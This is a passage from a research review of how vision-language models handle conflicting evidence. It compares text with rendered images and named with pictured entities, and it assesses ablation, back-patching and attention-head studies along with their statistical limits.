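The Qwen and InternVL models mostly followed whichever passage came last. On ConflictQA, InternVL3-8B followed the text on about 90% of prompts when the text came second, and the image on about 70% when the image came second. The form that a model followed more often changed with the order for 8 of the 13 models on ConflictQA and 6 on NQ-Swap. The LLaVA models followed the text in either order, and Claude followed the image more often in either order.

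Claude's preference for the image is less absolute than its score of +79.41 suggests. The score is based on Claude following the image on about 38% of prompts and the text on about 4%. On the remaining 58%, Claude didn't follow either passage three times, and it may often have kept to its memory, which held the right answer.

Some of the published figures for this test can't be right. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on NQ-Swap with the image first, $G$ is +33.10 and the raw gap is −20.18, but the two must have the same sign. If the raw gap is correct, seven models reverse on NQ-Swap. For GPT-4o on ConflictQA with the image first, $G$ is +4.40 and the raw gap is +15.00, which would require its two following rates to add up to more than 300%.

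Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found an effect of order in *Same evidence, different judgments*. They paired photographs and speech recordings with written descriptions that contradicted them, and swapped only their order. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, the model followed the photograph or recording more often when it came last, by 9.8 to 28.1 percentage points. They also found that an earlier study had moved the task instructions along with the evidence, which can reverse the result. Placing the image last lowered the share of answers that followed it by 28.6 points when the instructions moved, but raised it by 9.5 points when they stayed fixed. Lee and colleagues avoid this problem because their question comes after both passages in either order.

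For most models, the gaps were larger on ConflictQA than on NQ-Swap. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model's preference for one form grows as the passages become less alike. The two passages in an NQ-Swap prompt are nearly the same apart from the answer, while those in ConflictQA give separate accounts. But the datasets also differ in the fluency and source of their passages, so the comparison doesn't show that similarity caused the difference.

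### The right passage among distractors

In ordinary retrieval, the model usually has to find one useful passage among several that don't help. Lee and colleagues tested this with 170 questions from MS MARCO, a dataset of search queries. They gave the model the useful ("gold") passage either alone or in first, middle or last place among nine distractors. The distractors were always text, and the gold passage was either text or an image. They scored answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference answer's wording appears in the same order in the model's answer.

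Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose by 6.59 points when the gold passage in the middle of the prompt was given as an image. Lee and colleagues conclude that rendering a passage as an image reduces the "lost in the middle" problem, in which models make less use of passages in the middle of a long prompt. They also conclude that it could direct a model to important evidence.

The second conclusion is broader than the test supports. The gold passage was the only image among ten passages, so a model could have found it because it stood out, even if the model doesn't treat images differently in general. In a real system, nobody knows in advance which passage to render, and if all ten were rendered, the gold one would no longer stand out. A fair test would also render a random distractor as an image and measure how often it misleads the model.

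VLMs can make the least use of a passage when it comes at the end of the prompt, rather than in the middle. *Lost at the End* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) moved the gold passage among nine text distractors in questions about photos. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 45.2% of InfoSeek questions correctly with the gold passage first, 32.3% with it in the middle and 28.6% with it last. On both datasets, all three models scored 16 to 26 points higher with the gold passage first than with it last. In the two-passage test, by contrast, the last passage had the advantage. The tasks differ in many ways, including the number of passages and whether the others are relevant, so there is no general rule that a later passage has more influence.

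The prompt in the MS MARCO test told the models to use only the passages, and Lee and colleagues didn't select passages that contradicted the models' memory. The test therefore measures how well models find and use evidence. It doesn't show that an image makes them more likely to give up a remembered answer.

### Can the models read the image?

Poor legibility would lower a model's following rate for images, so it could explain why the LLaVA models favour text, but not why Claude favours images.

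Lee and colleagues checked legibility by asking Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3-8B and LLaVA-v1.6-7B to transcribe the rendered passages. All three scored above 98 out of 100 on ROUGE-L. LLaVA-v1.6-7B scored over 99 on both datasets, although it followed NQ-Swap passages only half as often when they were given as images rather than text. It is therefore unlikely that the model followed the images less because it couldn't recognise the words.

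A model that can transcribe a passage may still be unable to use it. *VLMs Read Aloud* (2026) reports that VLMs recognise more of the text in an image than they can use, and that this gap depends on the resolution and persists in larger models. In *Same Content, Different Answers* (2025), van Sprang, Samson and colleagues gave 15 models the same questions as text, as images and as a mixture of the two. Among questions whose text a model had transcribed perfectly, the share it answered the same way in all three forms ranged from 6.6% for the smallest DeepSeek model to 90.7% for GPT-5-mini. Nearly all the models were more accurate with text.

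Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, trace much of this loss of accuracy to shorter reasoning. Most of their models wrote answers 8.6 to 85 times shorter when the task was given as an image, and often skipped the intermediate steps. This suggests another possible reason for an image preference, since a model that reasons less may be less likely to compare a passage with what it remembers, and so may accept it more often. However, Lee and colleagues asked for answers of one to five words in both conditions, which left little room for written reasoning in either. A researcher could test the idea by letting the models reason at length and checking whether the gap shrinks when their reasoning is equally long in both forms.

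Lee and colleagues got their most striking result by changing how a model's software prepares an image for the vision encoder. Qwen2.5-VL normally adapts to the image's size. LLaVA-v1.6 fits the image onto one of a few fixed canvases, cuts it into tiles of 336 by 336 pixels, and adds a small copy of the whole image. When Lee and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL images prepared in LLaVA's way, its $G$ on NQ-Swap fell from +9.71 to −37.23, close to LLaVA's own −34.92. The +9.71 is higher than the +3.80 in their main results, probably because the two figures come from different sets of questions or different software.

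A $G$ of +9.71 means Qwen followed images about 1.2 times as often as text, and −37.23 means it followed them less than half as often. The model's weights and the prompt's wording stayed the same. The way images are prepared can therefore be enough to make a model favor text, without any change in what it has learned about the reliability of text and images.

The change may simply have made the passages harder to use. The tiles cut lines of text apart, and the overview is cropped to a square, so for a wide, short passage it contains only the middle of each line. Unlike LLaVA, Qwen didn't learn to process such tiles in training. A transcription test on Qwen with the new tiles would show whether it could still read the text, but Lee and colleagues report transcription only for the normal setup.

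Preparing LLaVA's images in Qwen's way had little effect, moving its $G$ from −34.92 to −30.91. This was a much weaker intervention, because it only resized each image before LLaVA's software cut it into tiles as usual, so image preparation may still matter for LLaVA.

Readability also doesn't fully explain which source a model prefers. In *Which Source Wins?*, Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026) gave six small VLMs the text of one arithmetic problem and an image of another. They gradually blurred the image or deleted and replaced letters in the text, and measured how the relative probability of the two answers changed. Five of the six models moved away from damaged text more than from damaged images, even after Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for how much each kind of damage reduced accuracy when the model had only that source. A single following rate for clean passages would miss such differences.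 *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) makes the same criticism of most earlier tests of conflicts between text and images.

### Salience and trust

An image of a passage can also influence a model because it stands out visually. Lee and colleagues tested this by changing colours in the two-passage prompts. Making all the text in the image red, or the whole background yellow, had a small effect on $G$. Applying the same colours only to the words that contained the answer had a much larger effect. They describe this larger effect as an upper limit, since a real system wouldn't know which words to mark.

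*Seeing Red, Thinking Bad* (2026) found that recolouring a few emotionally charged words in an image changed how VLMs judged the sentiment of the text. *Magnifying What Matters* (2026) deliberately makes some words more salient. Its method finds the parts of a page that the model attends to most, enlarges the words there, and runs the model again on the new page.

Highlighting shows that emphasis within an image matters, but the main test used plain black-on-white passages with no emphasised words, so salience could explain its results only if the whole image stood out from the surrounding prompt. Lee and colleagues add that images vary in a way that text doesn't, but text can also be emphasised, for example with capitals or asterisks. Without a test of emphasised text, we can't tell whether the effect of highlighting is specific to images.

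A third possibility is that the models treat images as more reliable than text, perhaps because a screenshot looks like a copy of a real document. None of these experiments tests this directly, but a researcher could do so by adding a source label to both forms, such as "from an official website" or "from an anonymous post". If this explains the preference, the label should affect how often the model follows the passage, and the gap between text and image should shrink when the source is clear in both.

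The models may also interpret the question differently depending on the format. In most training examples that combine an image and a question, the question is about the image. A model asked "What is the capital of France?" after a picture of a passage may therefore take this as a request to read the picture, while after the same passage in text it may take it as an ordinary question about France. Claude's gap would then reflect how it interprets the task rather than which source it trusts. Adding "according to the passage" to both prompts would help test this. If the gap disappeared, neither trust nor salience would be needed to explain it.

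Lee and colleagues tested only rendered text, and they note that photographs and charts may give different results. With a photograph, the model also has to recognise what is shown, and this step accounted for most of the lost accuracy in *TokenSwap*. Results for charts also differ from those for rendered text. When Ghosh and colleagues set charts against written reports, all six models moved away from a damaged chart more than from a damaged report, the opposite of the usual pattern with arithmetic problems. Replacing each chart with an image of a plain table gave the same result, so the bars and lines were not the cause.

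### Attempts to remove the difference

Lee and colleagues tried four ways of making models treat the two forms more equally, mostly on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and ConflictQA. The simplest was an instruction to consider the text and the image jointly. With two passages, this moved Qwen's $G$ from −68.97 to −17.54 when the image came first, and from +73.82 to +45.69 when the text came first. But it made GPT-5.4 favour images more, raising its $G$ from +1.80 to +71.26 and from +63.37 to +80.49, respectively. Instructions to focus on only one form were similarly unreliable.

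Fine-tuning worked better. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen on 2,620 examples. In 1,834 examples from NQ-Swap, an image contained a false passage and the model had to give the true answer. The rest paired images with claims that the images contradicted. With two passages, training lowered $G$ from +73.82 to +52.04 when the text came first, but hardly changed it when the image came first (−68.97 to −67.07).

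With one passage, the gap between text and images nearly disappeared. This could have happened because the model had started to ignore passages in both forms, so Lee and colleagues also report how often it followed images of false and true passages. The corresponding rates for text can be calculated from the normalised gaps they report.

| Following rate, % | False passage, text | False passage, image | True passage, text | True passage, image |
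|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 88 | 93 | 75 | 80 |
| After fine-tuning | 83 | 83 | 82 | 84 |

The fine-tuned model followed false passages less often and true ones more often. If the true passages contradicted its memory, as in the main test, a general shift towards memory can't explain both changes. The effect also extended to text passages, although all the false passages in the training data were images. The model still followed 83% of the false passages, so fine-tuning made it treat text and images more consistently but didn't make it much harder to mislead.

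The third method was direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one answer over another, here the true answer over the one in a false image. When the text came first, $G$ fell slightly, from +68.47 to +65.57. When the image came first, the model already favoured text, and training strengthened this preference, moving $G$ from −68.89 to −88.08.

The last method, steering, comes from *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multimodal Large Language Model* (2025). It changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes while answering, but not its weights. Lee and colleagues calculated the average difference between the model's activations when it followed the text and when it followed the image, then added this difference to the activations as the model wrote its answer. At the highest strength, $G$ fell from +77.77 to +60.00 with the text first, and from −38.64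 to −86.96 with the image first.

Lee and colleagues steered the model towards text in both orders, so it isn't surprising that steering failed to balance the two forms. When the model already favoured text, this could only worsen the imbalance. Steering towards the image in that case would have been a better test of whether the method can produce balance.

The tests with two passages were also small. After the memory check, only 135 pairs of ConflictQA passages remained for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the steering test used only part of them. Without any remedy, the model's $G$ with the image first was −68.98 in the main results but −38.64 in the steering test, a larger difference than most of the remedies produced. Small improvements, such as the one from +68.47 to +65.57, could easily be noise.

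A more direct approach, which Lee and colleagues did not test, would be to turn every passage into text before the model answers. *VLMs Read Aloud* reports that once the evidence is put into words, models can use the text in an image as well as they recognise it. If the transcription were accurate, a screenshot and its text would produce the same prompt, so the passage's original form could not affect the answer. But van Sprang and colleagues found that asking a model to transcribe an image before solving a task sometimes lowered its accuracy, though the original image was still in the prompt in that test. A separate transcription step would keep the image out of the prompt, but it would also lose any information in the layout.

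## The same entity named in words or shown in a picture

Lee and colleagues changed the form of the passage, whereas Paraselli and colleagues always gave it as text and changed whether the question named its subject or showed it in a picture. In both cases, the passage contradicted a fact the model knew. Both versions of a question ask for the same fact about the same entity, which avoids the main weakness of the WebQA comparison between text and image questions.

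### The pairs and the filter

The benchmark has 37,970 pairs, each made up of an entity and a short passage with one false statement about it.

| Subject | Facts asked about | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 476 celebrities | Occupation, birth year, nationality | 2,856 |
| Buildings | Country, completion year, architect | 16,230 |
| Artworks | Artist, current location | 18,884 |

The false answers are plausible. For buildings, the researchers drew them from 20 countries, 20 well-known architects, and years within 20 of the true one. The rest of the passage is true, so a passage might give a tower's real architect and completion year but the wrong country.

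The model was prompted to use both the context and its own knowledge and to answer in one to three words, with no instruction on which source to prefer if they conflicted. Another language model, Llama 3 8B, classified each answer as matching the remembered answer, the passage's answer, or neither.

Without the passage, each model first had to name the entity in the picture and answer the factual question correctly both from the name and from the picture. So a gap between named and pictured entities can't arise simply because the model doesn't recognise the picture or doesn't know the fact.

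These checks removed nearly all the pairs, leaving 1,088 (2.87%) for Ministral-3-8B and 2,600 (6.85%) for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The results are therefore about very famous entities. Memory may have less influence on answers about obscure ones, since Fouilhé and colleagues found in tests with text that many models gave memorised answers more often for countries that people write about more.

### How often the models answered from memory

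The table gives the percentage of answers that came from memory, first for named and then for pictured entities.

| Model | Celebrity's occupation | Building's country | Artwork's artist | Celebrity's birth year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.65 → 24.56 | 2.23 → 83.04 | 5.56 → 37.41 | 2.94 → 2.94 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.57 → 13.22 | 3.59 → 2.94 | 13.10 → 6.67 | 1.49 → 1.49 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 48.91 → 77.17 | 88.76 → 98.88 | 25.93 → 74.54 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
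| Ministral-3-14B | 59.80 → 74.51 | 91.11 → 98.33 | 37.40 → 84.73 | 7.00 → 4.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 25.61 → 60.67 | 21.81 → 34.80 | 3.95 → 52.19 | 2.11 → 2.11 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 42.95 → 59.94 | 80.88 → 83.39 | 24.24 → 63.64 | 1.32 → 4.61 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 14.37 → 21.56 | 35.17 → 55.51 | 14.52 → 24.45 | 2.87 → 2.87 |

Gemma-3-12B had the largest gap, on buildings. It gave the remembered country in 5 of 224 cases when the prompt named the building, and in 186 when the prompt showed a picture of it. A developer who tested this model only with named buildings would wrongly expect it to follow the passage almost always when users upload photos.

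In 28 of the 56 comparisons, which cover seven models and eight kinds of fact, models gave more memory answers for pictures, with the 95% confidence interval for the difference entirely above zero. In three, they gave fewer, with the interval entirely below zero. The other 25 show no clear difference. Some of the groups are tiny. Ministral-3-8B's rate for architects doubled from 30% to 60%, but with only ten answers, that is a change from three to six.

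Birth years are the clearest exception among the facts. The models could recall them but almost never answered from memory when the passage gave a different year, whether the celebrity was named or pictured. Gemma-3-27B is the exception among the models, with no clear gap in favour of memory on any fact. Size alone doesn't explain this, because Qwen2.5-VL-72B is much larger and still had a 20-point gap on buildings.

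Some of the "memory" answers could rest partly on visible evidence that a name doesn't provide, which may also explain the pattern across facts. The three facts with the largest gaps are ones that a picture can help to answer. Clothes can reveal an occupation, street signs can reveal a country, and the style of a painting can reveal the artist. The gaps were small or absent for a person's birth year and the country where a painting hangs, which a picture doesn't show.

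Paraselli and colleagues recognise this problem for occupations, where a basketball jersey may reveal the answer. They reply that buildings' locations and artworks' artists are much harder to infer without recognising the subject, and that their experiments on the mechanism gave similar results for all three. This is reasonable for buildings but less convincing for artists, since a model could recognise Van Gogh's brushwork in an unfamiliar painting. The large gaps also occur on the facts the models recalled best, so stronger memories could produce the same pattern. Testing unfamiliar paintings by the same artists would help separate the two explanations.

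### How a model recalls a fact about a named entity

To explain the gap, Paraselli and colleagues start from earlier work on how text models recall facts. A language model passes its tokens through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a token's vector by adding the output of attention, which draws on earlier tokens, and the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each token separately. An MLP can't retrieve anything from the passage itself, but it can add information stored in its weights.

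*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) shows that two text models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by" in three main steps. First, the MLPs in the early layers add many facts about the subject to the last token of its name. Next, the last token of the sentence takes in the relation, here ownership. Finally, attention in the upper layers extracts the matching fact, "Apple", from the subject's token.

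Two of their tests show this fairly directly. In the first, they converted the vector at the end of the name "Iron Man" into the words closest to it, which included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". In the second, they stopped the sentence's last token from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, and the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%.

Suppose a passage puts the Eiffel Tower in Tokyo and the prompt names the tower. Paraselli and colleagues propose that attention in the early layers connects this name to the same name in the passage. The MLPs at the name's tokens then add less stored information about the tower, so the model answers "Tokyo". If the prompt shows a photo instead, in their account, the model needs more layers to identify the building. The MLPs have already added "France" by the time the image tokens could be matched to the passage. Three experiments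 check parts of this account, using the smallest model tested from each family and the three facts with the largest gaps.

### Switching off the MLPs

The first experiment switches off, or ablates, the MLPs in five consecutive layers, but only at the tokens of the name or the picture. Paraselli and colleagues repeated this with the five layers starting at different depths and measured the change in

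$$M = \log P(y_p) - \log P(y_c),$$

where $y_p$ is the remembered answer and $y_c$ the passage's answer. If $M$ is 0, the two are equally likely, and if $M$ is 2, the remembered answer is about seven times as likely.

Ablation moved all three models substantially towards the passage for pictured entities, and much less for named ones. For pictured entities, the effect was largest in the early layers for Qwen and Gemma, and around layers 9 to 14 for Ministral. The memory answers for pictures therefore depend on processing at the image tokens, not only at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

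However, these MLPs may also help the model recognise the picture, so the test doesn't show that they supply the remembered fact. A model that no longer recognises the Eiffel Tower can't recall its country, and may instead give the only country in the prompt. Paraselli and colleagues found that ablation rarely produced answers that matched neither source, but this check wouldn't detect a model that no longer recognised the entity and copied the passage. Asking the ablated model to name the entity would be a better control.

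A picture also takes up far more tokens than a name, so the same ablation removes far more computation in the pictured case.

They also ablated the MLPs for birth years, but this produced no shift towards the passage for either named or pictured celebrities. This suggests that the MLPs at these tokens weren't promoting the remembered year, which would explain why birth years show no gap. It doesn't explain how the models answered these questions correctly without a passage.

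### Cutting the link to the passage

The second experiment tests why the MLPs matter so little for named entities. One explanation is that they always promote remembered facts weakly for names, and attention overwrites the result with the passage's answer. The other is that they would promote the fact strongly if attention to the passage didn't suppress the MLPs.

Paraselli and colleagues blocked the entity's tokens from attending to the passage, from the first layer up to a chosen layer. All other attention stayed in place, so the model could still read the passage when producing its answer. For entities named in words, this caused a large shift towards memory. When they repeated the run but restored the MLP outputs at the entity's tokens to their unblocked values, most of the shift disappeared.

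This result counts against the first explanation, because restoring the MLP outputs should have made little difference if attention only overwrote a weak signal. So attention to the passage works largely by changing what the MLPs do. For pictured entities, blocking attention to the passage caused only a small shift, and restoring the MLP outputs changed little more, because the passage had little effect at the image tokens to begin with.

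"Suppression" slightly overstates what the data show, because $M$ is a difference between two quantities. $M$ would fall if the passage made the MLPs add less of "France", more of "Tokyo", or both. Plotting the two probabilities separately would show which happens.

When Paraselli and colleagues blocked Gemma-3-27B's attention to the passage, the model shifted towards memory for both named and pictured entities. The passage does reach the image tokens in time in this model, which is also the one with no gap between named and pictured entities.

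### Giving the picture a head start

If the model recognises a picture too late, supplying a finished representation of it from the start should remove the problem. This is the idea behind back-patching, which Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) introduced for text models in *Hopping Too Late*. They studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the model must first find John Lennon and then his wife. Sometimes a model could recall each fact separately but failed to combine them. Back-patching copies a token's vector from a later layer into an earlier one, which gives the model more layers in which to finish. With the best choice of layers for each prompt, this could correct up to 66% of the failures.

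Paraselli and colleagues ran each model on the picture without the contradicting passage and recorded the vectors of the image tokens in the second half of the layers. They then inserted these vectors into the first layer of a new run that included the passage. The share of answers from memory fell in all three models, eventually to near the level for entities named in words. Gemma reached that level with vectors from the middle layers, and Ministral only with vectors from later ones.

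The vectors can't have carried the passage's answer into the new run, because they came from a run without the passage. The result also makes it unlikely that images are inherently resistant to contradiction, since the prompt still contained an image and no name.

But a model could also give fewer answers from memory because the transplant had damaged its recall. If the damaged model copied its answers from the passage, a count of answers that match neither source would again not reveal the damage. Inserting the same vectors without a contradicting passage would settle this by showing whether the model still recalls the fact.

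This control matters more because back-patching had done little for recall from pictures in earlier work. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) used back-patching on questions that three LLaVA models had answered wrongly from a picture but their text-only base models had answered correctly. It recovered 13% of the answers, compared with 16% for a baseline that copied MLP outputs from the base model into randomly chosen positions. When they chose the positions systematically, the copied outputs recovered 35%, which is good evidence that these models were missing the early MLP step, but not that back-patching supplies it.

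### How late is late?

The idea that recognition takes up too many layers came from studies without any conflict. Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, asked five models about entities that they had correctly identified in pictures. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 45.3% of the questions correctly from the name but only 27.6% from the picture. When the question was about the spouse or parent of the person shown, a common mistake was to name the person shown. This is what we would expect from a model that recognizes the person but has too few layers left to recall the fact about them.

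They also swapped the image tokens of one entity for those of another at different layers. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the swap changed which entity the model named until about layer 20 of 32. After that, the information had already moved to later tokens. In other LLaVA-type models, the swap stopped having this effect between layers 17 and 24.

Paraselli and colleagues cite a study by Venhoff and colleagues as evidence of slow recognition, but that study found early recognition in two of the three models Paraselli and colleagues studied. Venhoff and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict an image's content from a model's vectors at each layer. The probes did poorly until the middle or late layers in the three LLaVA models, but did well from the start in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. These two models also used roughly the same layers to recall facts from pictures as from names.

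The two results may be compatible. The probes had to distinguish 50 everyday categories from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photos, and recognizing a kind of animal is easier than recognizing a particular cathedral. A probe can also find information that the model's own attention doesn't yet use. And Paraselli and colleagues' account requires fairly early recognition, because if the MLPs add "France" at the image tokens, those tokens must already identify the tower in some form. The match between the picture and the name in the passage may be what comes too late.

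Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, provide evidence for such a mismatch. They gave three models matching tasks in text and images, and traced the attention heads and MLP neurons that each version depended on. On average, only 18% of these components were the same for both. Swapping the components that processed the question between the two versions made little difference, but swapping those that processed the image or its text equivalent reduced performance to the level obtained with random components. The vectors for an image became similar to those for the equivalent text only in later layers, including in Gemma-3-12B. Back-patching, which feeds the image vectors from later layers back into earlier ones, closed about a third of the accuracy gap between images and text across the five tasks, but it raised accuracy on recalling facts by only 0.3 to 2.4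 percentage points.

That comparison used image and text vectors from the same layer, which may make images look less language-like than they are. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) compared image tokens with text tokens from several different layers. Across 15 VLMs, it matched 68% of image tokens to a fitting word, compared with 24% to 32% for two older methods. Even in the earliest layers, most image tokens had a sensible match, but the matching text often came from around layers 8 to 16, so image tokens seem to enter the model already resembling partly processed text.

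This qualifies the claim that pictures acquire meaning late. But a token that matches "tower" early on still doesn't identify the Eiffel Tower, and the conflict depends on recognising the particular entity. A format mismatch could also contribute, because the model may have to match an image token in layer 1 with name tokens that are at a much earlier stage of processing. Back-patching doesn't separate these possibilities, since vectors from later layers may both identify the entity better and look more like text.

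A model's ability to recall facts from pictures also doesn't predict its behaviour under conflict. Venhoff and colleagues found that Gemma-3-12B scored 40% from both names and pictures and Gemma-3-27B scored 46% from both, yet only the 12B model has the gap under conflict. Qwen2.5-VL-72B did better from pictures (53%) than its text-only base model did from names (49%). Good recall from a picture may make the remembered fact more available to compete with the passage.

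### Changing the prompt

Asking a model to reason before it answers (chain-of-thought prompting) might get around late recognition, because once the model has written "Eiffel Tower", the name is in the prompt as text. Paraselli and colleagues had models write the entity's name, then three or four sentences of reasoning, then the answer. The table gives the percentage of memory answers with and without this reasoning.

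| Model | Named, direct | Pictured, direct | Named, reasoning | Pictured, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 11.43 | 35.56 | 15.34 | 42.64 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.47 | 31.68 | 15.17 | 31.12 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 32.05 | 62.02 | 2.50 | 33.14 |

The gap hardly changed for Qwen and Ministral. For Gemma it fell from 27 points to 16, but only because the model answered from memory more often when the entity was named. Reasoning made Ministral follow the passage far more often in both conditions, though this may be due as much to the two worked examples in the prompt as to the reasoning itself.

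By contrast, reasoning often helps on questions that involve no conflict. In Venhoff and colleagues' tests, it raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on pictured entities from 28% to 43%. Both results could be explained if writing the entity's name gives the model better access to its memory. That would help when memory is the only source, but it wouldn't make the model more likely to follow the passage when the two conflict.

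Adding images to the context had a larger effect. Paraselli and colleagues replaced the names of celebrities and buildings in the passages with pictures, so that a passage might read "The person pictured is best known as a novelist". When the question showed the same picture, all three models answered from memory less often, at close to the rate for named entities with an ordinary passage. They answered from memory more often when the question used the name instead. The rate seems to depend on whether the passage and the question present the entity in the same form, rather than on whether the question contains an image.

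This result also limits how much visible clues can explain, because the models followed the passage more often even though the question's picture still showed the jersey or the street sign.

The improvement was weaker with a different picture of the same entity. A real system will rarely retrieve the exact photo a user uploads, so this weaker effect is the relevant one in practice.

Jia, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Knowledge Conflict for Large Multimodal Models*, had already tested evidence of this kind, with a different image of the entity beside a false text. On open-ended questions about facts such as birth years and occupations, all three models with published figures followed the evidence more often than their memory. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, gave the false answer 62% of the time and its original answer 26%. The paper still concludes that VLMs favour memory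 overall, but this result came largely from cases where the text misidentified the picture, for example by calling the Empire State Building the Eiffel Tower, and where it is sensible to trust the picture. The study had no condition in which the entity was named, so these figures can't confirm the gap.

Another remedy is to identify the pictured entity in a separate step, then ask the question with the entity's name instead of the picture. This recreates the named condition if the identification is right, but otherwise the model will answer about the wrong entity. The risk is serious, since *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (2026) reports that misrecognition caused 76.3% of four models' errors on ViQuAE, a set of questions about pictured entities.

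### Preferring memory or missing the connection

All of this assumes that the model recognizes the passage as being about the pictured entity, but it may not. A passage about "the Eiffel Tower" doesn't mention the photo, and a model that fails to connect the two will answer from memory, as if it had no relevant document. That would be a failure to match text and image rather than a preference for memory over context.

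VLMs have trouble matching an object in a picture to its description in words. In *Vision-Language Models Struggle to Align Entities across Modalities*, Alonso, Azkune and colleagues (2025) showed models a scene of three to ten simple objects together with a written list of the objects' properties. To answer a question, a model had to find an object by a property given in one source and read off a second property from the other. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was over 99% accurate when both properties were in the same source, but its accuracy fell to 75.7% when it had to go from image to text and to 84.5% from text to image. People scored 97.9% in both directions. Most of the model's wrong answers were properties of other objects in the scene, so its usual mistake was picking the wrong object.

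This explanation also fits the effect of adding pictures to the passage. Two copies of the same picture are easy to match, two different pictures of one person are harder, and a name and a picture are harder still. Back-patching could also work by making the match easier.

The birth-year results suggest that the models did not completely fail to match the photos to the passages. Given the same kind of passage and photos of the same group of celebrities, the same models almost never answered with the birth year they remembered. If they had treated the passage as irrelevant to the photo, they should have relied on memory here too. The passages are also easier to match than Alonso and colleagues' scenes, because each describes a single entity and most of its statements are true.

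The reasoning test supports the same conclusion. Once a model has written down the celebrity's name, it can match it exactly to the name in the passage. Yet Qwen2.5-VL-7B still answered from memory 27 points more often when the celebrity was shown in a picture than when named in words. Failing to notice that the passage is about the person shown is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

A weaker version of the rival explanation is still possible, and it is close to what Paraselli and colleagues propose. The model may eventually make the connection, but too late or too weakly to keep the remembered fact out of the answer. The bias would then be a side effect of the order of processing and wouldn't require a general tendency to rely more on memory when given a picture. This account also differs from one based on attention heads that control whether the model follows an image or its memory. Researchers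 have studied those heads using photos that themselves contradict what a model knows.

The pairs that the filter discarded could provide a direct test. Qwen2.5-VL-7B recognised the building in 522 of the architect pairs but passed the check on the architect in only 24. When the model doesn't know a building's architect, it has no remembered answer to use instead of the passage. A researcher could show it one of these buildings with two passages, one about that building and one about another, each naming a different architect. If the model reliably picked the right architect, it could connect the picture to its passage, and its answers from memory about better-known facts would come down to preference or timing. If it picked at random, much of the gap would come from failing to match the picture to its passage.

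## Photographs that contradict what the model knows

In Paraselli and colleagues' tests, a picture only identified the subject, and a text passage made the false claim. Other researchers use the picture itself as the evidence. They show a model a counterfactual image, which contradicts what the model would expect, such as a blue strawberry or a horse with five legs, and check whether the answer follows the image or the model's memory. The answers follow memory about a fifth of the time in some of these tests and three quarters of the time in others.

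### The wolf and the sun

In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) built their test from WHOOPS!, a collection of 500 images of implausible scenes. For each image, GPT-4o wrote an unfinished sentence with one ending that fits common sense and another that fits the image. For an image of a wolf howling at the sun, the sentence is "The wolf is howling at the". GPT-4o also listed possible next words for each ending, such as "moon" and "night" for common sense, and "sun" and "daylight" for the image.

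The researchers ran each sentence with and without its image. For the wolf, the probabilities of the next word were:

| Model | "moon", no image | "moon", with image | "sun", with image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 78% | 17% | 26% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 100% | 0.02% | 44% |

The researchers dropped sentences for which the model favoured the word that matched the image even without the image, which left 436 sentences for LLaVA-NeXT and 432 for Gemma. Both models therefore favoured the remembered word in all their remaining sentences when they had no image. With the image, LLaVA-NeXT favoured the remembered word in only 27% of cases and Gemma in 24%.

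These rates come from comparing only two words per sentence. Even in the wolf example, more than half of each model's probability went to words other than "moon" and "sun", so we can't conclude that the models would describe the image correctly in the other three quarters of cases.

### Attention heads that favour the image or memory

Ortu and colleagues then searched for the attention heads behind these answers. They used the logit lens, which converts a head's output at the last token into a score for every word in the vocabulary. If "sun" scores higher than "moon", the head favours the image. They selected the 20 heads that most consistently favoured the image's word and the 20 that most consistently favoured the remembered one. Both groups were mostly in the final layers. In LLaVA-NeXT, the image heads gave 61% of their attention to the image, compared with 29% for the memory heads and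 22% for the average head.

To test whether these heads affect the answer, the researchers changed their attention at the last token, multiplying the image heads' attention to the image by $1-\lambda$ and the memory heads' attention to the text by $1+\lambda$, so a positive $\lambda$ favours memory and a negative one favours the image. In LLaVA-NeXT, this could raise the share of answers that followed memory from 27% to 74%, or lower it to 16%. In Gemma, it raised the share to 83%, from a starting rate that the paper gives as 18% in one place and 24% in another. The same change to 100 randomly chosen heads had little effect.

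This shows that the selected heads influence the answer, but not that they determine whether it comes from the image or from memory. If less information from the image reaches the last token, the model will answer from memory more often, wherever in the network that choice takes place. Ortu and colleagues also changed both groups of heads at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) tested the image heads separately. They used half of the images to pick the heads, and on the other half they replaced each head's output with its average value. This reversed 11.8% of the answers that had followed the image in LLaVA-NeXT and 1.8% in Gemma-3-12B. Ortu and colleagues' combined change to the image and memory heads had reversed a net 64% and 79%, respectively. Much of that larger effect may have come from the memory heads, although the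 two studies also intervened in different ways.

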